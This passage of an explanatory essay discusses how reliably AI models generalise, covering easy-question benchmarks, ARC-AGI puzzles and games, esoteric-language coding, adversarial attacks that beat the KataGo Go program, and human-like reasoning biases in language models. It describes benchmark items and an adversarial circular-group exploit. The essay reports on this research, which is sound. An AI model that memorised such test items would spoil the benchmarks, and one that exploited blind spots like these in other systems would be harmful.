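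R1 eventually decoded the text, but all five of its attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3 were wrong. Each time it either swapped two neighbouring letters or got one letter wrong, so it clearly had the right method but applied it inaccurately. McCoy and colleagues propose letting models run Python code, which shifts every letter correctly even when the result is improbable.

### Easy questions, right every time

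Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested much newer models in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026. They both varied the wording of tasks and had the models attempt them repeatedly. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four close variants of an elementary task. It covers 20 abilities, including simple arithmetic, cause and effect, following restrictions on the form of an answer, and manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning. Some prompts use images, such as one where the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

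The team tested 18 models, including leading ones and their faster, cheaper versions. The best five had a pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, of 96% to 98%. The strictest measure, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if every attempt on every variant succeeds. On this measure, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%, so on average they failed at least once in about one family in seven. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one attempt to succeed. Across the 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

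These figures do not show how much of the unreliability comes from wording. A model that always fails one variant in a family gets the same strict score for that family as a model that occasionally fails each variant, but only the first is consistently sensitive to the change in wording. Comparing the family scores with pass^4 on single prompts would help distinguish the two cases.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. Many of these mistakes are probably not logical errors, because a model that misreads the colour of a letter can still reason correctly from what it misread. The exam is therefore stronger evidence about perception than about reasoning, and the strict scores would presumably be higher on the text questions alone.

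The questions are also not typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts. They ran this selection in May and June 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They wrote new questions so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. Each question also had to be simple to explain and easy for people, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

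This filter favours questions on which models are unreliable. If all five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the probability of at least one failure in the 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If they had a 99.9% chance, it would be 2%, so questions that models almost never miss would rarely get in. The strict scores come from questions already known to cause trouble, and models would probably do better on a random sample of the easy questions people ask them.

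The same filter makes progress hard to measure. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant gains by leading models over the preceding six months. We would expect some improvement even if the models had stayed the same, because a model will usually correctly answer a question on the next attempt if the question qualified through one unlucky failure. Google is also running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but it also selects questions because models failed them.

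### A shoot-out in which misses score

A rewording can also make the instructions contradict what normally happens in the world. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) did this with a penalty shoot-out between two football teams. The model was given a list of ten shots, five from each team, and had to determine which team won or whether they tied. In some versions the researchers changed only the objects, so that teams earned ice cream or cars for each hit, or shot a net into a ball. In others they changed the scoring, so that a miss earned the point or the lowest total won. Every version still required counting up to five for each team and comparing the totals.

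They tested 14 models on 100 matches for each version. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The price groups contain only models that do not reason at length.

| Version | Five cheap models | Seven expensive models | Two reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rules | 98.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Ice cream for a hit | 98.8 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Net shot into a ball | 98.4 | 93.3 | 100 |
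| Lowest total wins | 99.2 | 91.0 | 100 |
| A miss scores | 95.6 | 84.6 | 100 |
| A miss scores, net shot into a ball | 96.4 | 83.1 | 100 |

Strange objects made almost no difference to accuracy, but rewarding misses lowered it. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% under normal rules to 48% when misses were rewarded. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, perhaps because the expensive group included several older models. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes in any version, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Flash from the cheap group. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the drops in accuracy mainly apply to an earlier generation.

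The prompt contradicted itself by stating that each team shoots five times in a match and also that a team can shoot only once. Every version had this contradiction, so it does not explain why the task was harder when misses were rewarded, but it may have caused some of the errors under normal rules.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy, even for the reasoning models, which dropped to 91% under the rule that misses score. The average for all 14 models also fell under normal rules, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the unfamiliar rules were not the main cause. Albright and colleagues took the questions for this test from the half that models had found hardest, so the comparison exaggerates the harm. But this selection is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' losses, since they had made no errors without the examples.

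It is unclear whether the weaker models were following the usual rules of football or just miscounting. In a further test on six models, wrong answers often came with greater uncertainty about the next token, and Albright and colleagues accept that such errors could be random mistakes. A simple way to find out would be to check how often the wrong answers named the team that would have won under normal rules.

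## Unfamiliar rules and opponents

In the penalty shoot-outs, the prompt included the strange rules. Other tests omit the rules, so a model has to work them out from examples or by experimenting. If the designers invent a new rule for every problem, no model can have learned that rule in training. Each problem must also contain enough evidence to identify the rule, since otherwise a wrong answer would reflect a flaw in the test. Designers can check this by giving the problems to ordinary people who have not prepared for them.

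The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first one in 2019, when he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how well it performs particular tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. If the red rectangle has two holes, for example, the solver must colour every shape with two holes red. In another, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects outside it and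 fits them into holes of the same shape. Each operation is simple, so the difficulty is in combining them.

The foundation tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. It therefore describes all the puzzles as solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean everyone can solve them all. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted and took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle.

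In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues regard as noise. The winners of that year's ARC Prize competition reached 24% with a small model that they trained on artificial puzzles and then further during the test. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC files use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned the numbers or named the test.

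A puzzle can be new and still be in distribution, like a three-digit sum missing from the adder's training data. If a model has been trained on enough similar puzzles, it may need much less adaptation to score well on hidden ones than the designers intended. The colour numbers show that Gemini had probably seen ARC data, but not how much practice helped it or any other model.

### Games without instructions

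ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers gave the hidden ones largely different mechanics so that practice on the public games would be of limited use.

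In a public game called ls20, the player must match the colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy, as jyesawtellrickson explains in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*. A person can discover most of this by trying the keys for a minute. Later levels add new mechanics.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a scoring formula that rewards players for needing few actions. For each level that a model completes,

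score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first try. A cap limits the bonus for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

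Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The average tester therefore did much worse than the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games might suggest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The early models had barely begun to learn the games. The best at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The formula reflects both the levels a model completes and the actions it uses, so this is not the share of games finished. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game would score 6.7% if it used as many actions as people did, and about 0.27% if it used five times as many, the most the foundation allowed.

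ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two slightly later models, both of which also scored under 0.5%. The models often discovered what a control did without working out its purpose in the game. In one game, the player rotates a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed both the rotation and the paint by its sixth step, but it never combined the two observations. The models also mistook new games for existing ones. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

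Success in an unfamiliar game could also rest on a wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The assumption happened to work on that level, much as a shortcut works on the training distribution. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

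Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's method of managing the conversation.

### What the model keeps between moves

The standard harness sends the model the current game state and prompts it for an action. The model can carry information forward in its visible replies, but the harness discards its private chain of thought after every move and drops the oldest messages once the conversation gets too long. OpenAI objected in July that this makes the model work out the game almost from scratch on every turn.

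To test this, OpenAI kept the chain of thought and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a step it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The harness may have partly caused the failure to learn from one level to the next, which ARC Prize had attributed to the models.

The foundation now reports results for both arrangements. The table shows Astra's scores on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

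| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did far better with reasoning set to "none" in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. That is true of the reasoning setting, but the harness did not solve the games. As ARC Prize describes it, OpenAI's harness preserves and summarises what the model has already worked out. Neither function gives hints about the rules, so Astra must have inferred them itself.

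The comparison with Sol also suggests that the model matters a great deal. Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with a similar harness, while Astra scored over 96% on the hidden ones at every setting. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%. Some news coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of the new model with that of the harness.

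Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because, without a private chain of thought, it wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. Astra's notes were unusually compact, with an invented shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the moves it still had to make.

Which harness is fairer depends on what is being measured. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the human testers' conditions. The standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and it is the same for every company's model. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should manage under those conditions too.

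A harness can also contain its builders' insight into the games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. This example only partly supports that conclusion, because the builders had worked with neither game and the harness still helped on one.

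With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Models that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration even when they eventually won. The formula ignores the cost of computing. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

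Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. A more basic uncertainty is whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden protects against memorised solutions, but not against practice on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

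### Programming in rare languages

A programmer who can sort a list should be able to do it in a new language after reading the manual. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether language models can do this with five esoteric languages, which people invent mostly for fun. For instance, a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play, and one in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

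These languages are good candidates for an out-of-distribution test because very little code exists in them. They have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them. All five can still express any computation that Python can.

The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six test cases. Sharma and Chopra put each language's documentation in the prompt and tried five strategies, including worked examples and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code. For each language, the table shows the best result that any of five models achieved with any strategy, and the number of public projects listed on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

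| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score in a rare language by solving nine of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem in the harder tiers. Giving the models three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, and allowing eight attempts at each problem helped only slightly more. The best models scored perfectly in Python, so they knew the algorithms and must have failed at expressing them in the rare languages.

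In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually wrote valid programs, but many of these did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, most of their programs would not run. Programs in Whitespace, for example, often contained visible characters.

One objection is that people find these languages hard too. Brainfuck has eight commands, and they can only change a memory cell by one at a time. To add one cell to the next, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. The program also has to convert typed digits into numbers and the result back into digits. In Python, the addition is `a + b`. A Brainfuck program therefore has many more places to go wrong, and someone who had just read the manual would probably make many mistakes.

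Sharma and Chopra accept that the languages are exotic by design, so their comparison with Python changes both familiarity and difficulty. Scarcity does not seem to fully explain the scores in the table. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck but a higher score, and Whitespace has the lowest score although it is more common than three of the others. A fairer test of familiarity would use an invented language that is as convenient as Python but has different words and symbols. Results from programmers equally new to the languages would also help.

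On the benchmark, GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries could not reliably apply a manual to a task they could do easily in a familiar notation. Those models date from March 2026 or earlier, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so the results are a poor guide to what Astra could do.

### Circular groups in Go

The rules of Go have stayed essentially the same for centuries, but an opponent can still lead a program into unfamiliar positions. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

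KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than the best professionals. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. Each position it examines counts as one *visit*, so more visits mean a more thorough search. The network learned mainly from games that KataGo played against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play well in the usual sense. The adversary let KataGo surround one of its groups with a closed ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

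The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A plausible explanation is that KataGo counts some of a ring-shaped group's liberties twice and therefore overestimates the group's safety. Its convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may add up liberties step by step along the connected stones. This works for a line or a branching shape, but on a ring the information can travel all the way round and return to where it started. Self-play training would rarely have corrected the mistake, because neither side had learned to attack a ring.

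A low error rate offers less protection against an adversary than against ordinary opponents. If a program misjudges one position in 100,000 and a game passes through 250 positions, it would meet a position it misjudges in about one game in 400 against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who knows how to reach such a position could do so in nearly every game. KataGo's record against ordinary players was good evidence of how well it handled the positions those players produce, but not of how well it handled positions that an adversary had learned to create.

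### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attack as well. Another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

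These win rates are well below the original 97%, and the researchers think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But they adapted the new adversaries from an earlier one, so they did not have to find a strategy from scratch.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two more thorough defences. In one, they repeatedly trained an adversary and then retrained the Go program against it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can use attention to compare distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained adversaries beat both defences. The transformer's failure is evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness, although both designs could have learned a similar faulty way of counting liberties.

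The adversaries that beat the later versions of KataGo mostly used the same circular attack with different arrangements of stones inside the ring. According to Tseng and colleagues, these arrangements make little difference to which moves are best, and a human player can easily respond to all of them correctly. The extra training seems to have taught KataGo to recognise particular rings without teaching it the general rule that a surrounded ring can be captured.

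## Errors shared with people

Human players don't share KataGo's weakness against rings, but language models may pick up people's mistakes because they learn from text that people wrote. Psychologists have studied errors in logic for decades, and researchers now run the same experiments on language models to see which errors the models share with people.

### Walking whales and four cards

A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example:

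- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

The argument "all mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid even though its conclusion is false, because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. Flowers need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, since tortoises also need water and aren't flowers.

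Belief bias leads people to judge arguments by whether the conclusions are believable. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another well-known test, the *selection task*, in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

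The answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 can break the rule, so the D might have the wrong number behind it and the 7 might have a D. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3. Most people choose the D, but many more choose the 3 than the 7, and usually fewer than 10% get the whole answer right. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The logic is the same, but it is easy to see that the beer drinker and the 16-year-old need checking.

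### The same questions for models and people

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on both tasks and on a simpler one, inference between sentences. One example of the simpler task is "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…", with the options "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The team wrote new questions so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. For each logical form, they wrote versions that agreed with common beliefs, contradicted them, or used nonsense words. For the selection task, they used realistic, arbitrary and nonsense rules instead.

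A later version of the paper compared five models (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5) with two groups of people in the UK, one of 625 and one of 360. It measured *content effects*, the gain in accuracy when the subject matter supports the correct inference.

On inference between sentences, people and models were both highly accurate, and neither showed a statistically significant content effect. On syllogisms, the people and all five models showed a significant effect. The main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, as in Evans's experiment.

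On the selection task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, the people did not do significantly better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat it, and only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better on realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

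The models resembled people on individual questions as well as in average scores. Syllogisms that people found hard were often hard for the models, and the models tended to be less confident on questions that people answered slowly. But their errors on the selection task differed. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3, an error psychologists call *matching bias*. The models did this less, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. This difference is uncertain, because scoring the answers another way made the models' errors look more like people's in some cases.

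### Do reasoning models still show the effects?

Lampinen and colleagues' models had to answer without writing out any steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, compared answers with and without steps on syllogisms. They defined the content effect as the average of two differences in accuracy:

- on valid arguments, accuracy with plausible conclusions minus accuracy with implausible ones
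- on invalid arguments, accuracy with implausible conclusions minus accuracy with plausible ones

Without writing out its steps, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.9% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones. The content effect, which is the average of these two gaps, was (39.1 + 30.5) ÷ 2, or about 35 percentage points. Writing out the steps reduced it to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, the effect fell from 21 points to less than two.

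The best of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested had almost no belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B were right more than 98% of the time even when logic and belief conflicted. The average bias across all 14 was 11 points, but this figure is unreliable because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, about three-quarters of their "conflict" problems were valid and about three-quarters of the others were invalid. A model that answered "invalid" every time would appear to have a bias of 52 points without using any beliefs.

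A tendency to call arguments invalid explains the 28-point bias reported for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking. The model recognised only 43% of valid arguments but nearly all invalid ones, and those two rates alone would produce a gap of about 30 points. This fault is different from accepting conclusions because they sound true. Researchers are still working on belief bias, and a 2026 competition described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lowers a system's score if plausibility affects its judgements of validity.

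Models still have more trouble with the selection task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared arbitrary rules about letters and numbers with rules about what people must do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The models could choose any number of cards and had to get all of them right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four open reasoning models given no worked examples in the prompt.

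| Model | Rules about conduct | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |

The gap resembles the one in people, but the errors on arbitrary rules do not. People tend to choose the cards mentioned in the rule, whether or not it contains "not". To test for this tendency, called matching bias, Abe and colleagues added "not" to some of the rules. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter, the cards to turn over are the odd number and the uppercase letter, so people's usual choice is correct.

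The reasoning models' errors showed the opposite pattern from matching bias. GPT-OSS-120B unnecessarily chose the card that satisfied the second half of an arbitrary rule in 2 of 40 problems when the card matched the rule's wording, and in 10 of 40 when it did not. All four models date from 2025, and larger commercial models may well do better.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

In an older experiment, from 1960, Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and keep the wrong guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess. Only six participants gave the right rule the first time they announced one, and these six had proposed many more triples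 that conflicted with their own guesses than the others did.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a similar task with a range of rules and up to 45 turns. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the model looked for contrary evidence less often. Without reasoning, it proposed about one triple that conflicted with its guess for every two that fitted. With reasoning, it proposed about one for every seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 73%, and proposed about two conflicting triples for every three that fitted.

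Techniques that psychologists developed for people, such as asking them to think of an opposite case, raised the average success rate of the six reasoning set-ups from 42% to 56%. Preferring triples that fit the guess can be reasonable, though, when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because a fitting triple can then get a "no" and refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which this strategy works badly.

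### A model trained to choose as people do

Most language models pick up human errors, if at all, as a side effect of learning from text. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained one to predict what people do in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. They collected 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

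The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by its average loss, where the loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to what the person actually chose. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

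| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Additional option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama. In the second test, participants used magic carpets to look for treasure, while the version of the task in the training data used spaceships. The third test added a third option to a two-option gambling task. This was a fairly mild change, since other gambling tasks in the training data had more than three options.

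The logic questions were the furthest from the training data, which the researchers had deliberately kept free of logic experiments. Centaur improved on Llama, but its score was still poor. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which offers five answers to each. If the experiment also offered five, giving every answer a 20% chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

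Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete three kinds of experiment with its own previous choices as input. In one gambling task, its performance and its exploration of uncertain options were similar to people's. In a game that required predicting another player's move, it was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about an artificial agent with matched statistics, a difference people had also shown.

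### Prediction without an explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but deny that it is a step towards a theory of the mind. They argue that a theory of memory has to propose a mechanism and rule out some possibilities, such as remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur's method offers no mechanism and could probably fit data from creatures with such a memory just as well.

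Centaur's failure to predict the artificial agent shows that its training made it specific to people. That failure doesn't answer this objection, which is about what the method could have learned from other data. According to Orr and colleagues, the Centaur team first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, but made this claim much more cautiously in the 2025 *Nature* paper.

Critics also object that Centaur can answer from statistical cues when the task instructions are changed or removed. This is a serious possibility in the main test, because the text includes the participant's earlier choices. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that predicted choices from this habit alone, with no information about the machines or the goal, would score 0.50, better than the specialised models' average of 0.56. In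 the simulations, Centaur had to produce the whole sequence of choices itself, which is some evidence that it does more than continue a person's habits. But it had trained on the same kinds of experiment, so the simulations don't show that it followed the instructions.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether the close fit required training on human choices. On the treasure-hunting task, other language models given only information about the task's structure fit nearly as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit on this task is therefore weak evidence that Centaur has acquired anything distinctively human.

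### The same score for different reasons

Da Pelo and colleagues call it an *ascription fallacy* to infer from matching behaviour that a machine works as people do. The selection task shows how easily this inference can fail, because accuracy alone could not have distinguished Lampinen and colleagues' participants from guessers. The participants were about as accurate as someone picking two cards at random, but they favoured the cards that the rule mentioned.

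Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for belief bias. Models may copy bad arguments from their training data. Or they may develop the bias even without human errors in that data, because expecting believable statements helps to predict text, just as it helps people in everyday situations. For example, suppose that a reasoner's check of an argument's logic is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of the arguments it sees that have believable conclusions are valid. When the check indicates that such an argument is invalid, the odds are still 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, that it is valid. The reasoner will therefore be right more often if it accepts the argument, but this policy fails on a test where half of the arguments are invalid. The effect of text probability on GPT-4's cipher answers may have a similar origin, but it produced errors that a person shifting letters one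 at a time would be unlikely to make.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a cause of the bias inside the models. They computed a direction for validity by subtracting a model's average internal activity when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid". They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether statements were true. The cosine between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64 in their two main models, while unrelated concepts gave values close to 0. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could change whether it judged an argument valid, so the overlap probably causes some of the bias.

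This result explains how the bias operates in those models but not how training produced it, and it is not evidence that the human brain works the same way. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data and objective in controlled ways to find out which produces the bias.

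## The argument that human-like reasoning must be fallible

Different training data might remove belief bias, but a line of mathematical argument going back to Alan Turing concerns errors that no training could remove.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed his own related result that any computer answering yes-or-no questions will answer some wrongly or not at all, however much time and memory it has. For example, the computer can be given a description of a machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. It fails when the description is related to its own design in a certain simple way.

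Turing disputed the argument that these theorems show a machine could never equal the human mind. He replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, so he saw little reason for them to feel superior when a machine gives one. And a question that one machine gets wrong doesn't show that all machines would fail, because another may answer it correctly.

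He had already made a sharper point in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. The theorems limit machines that must never err, and a machine that may make mistakes can still be intelligent. Even earlier, in a design proposal quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing suggested that a computer might play very good chess if its users accepted "occasional serious mistakes".

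Turing's 1950 paper also distinguishes errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, which are false statements by a machine working as designed. Turing expected any machine that generalises from experience to make some errors of conclusion, but he did not argue that intelligence requires mistakes. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to arguing that it does.

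### Two treatments and one dose

Their main example is a medical problem. A patient has two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a drug at rates of a₁ and a₂ per second, and needs a total dose of 1. How long should each treatment last if the total time is to be as short as possible? In symbols, the task is to choose x₁ and x₂, neither of them negative, to

minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1

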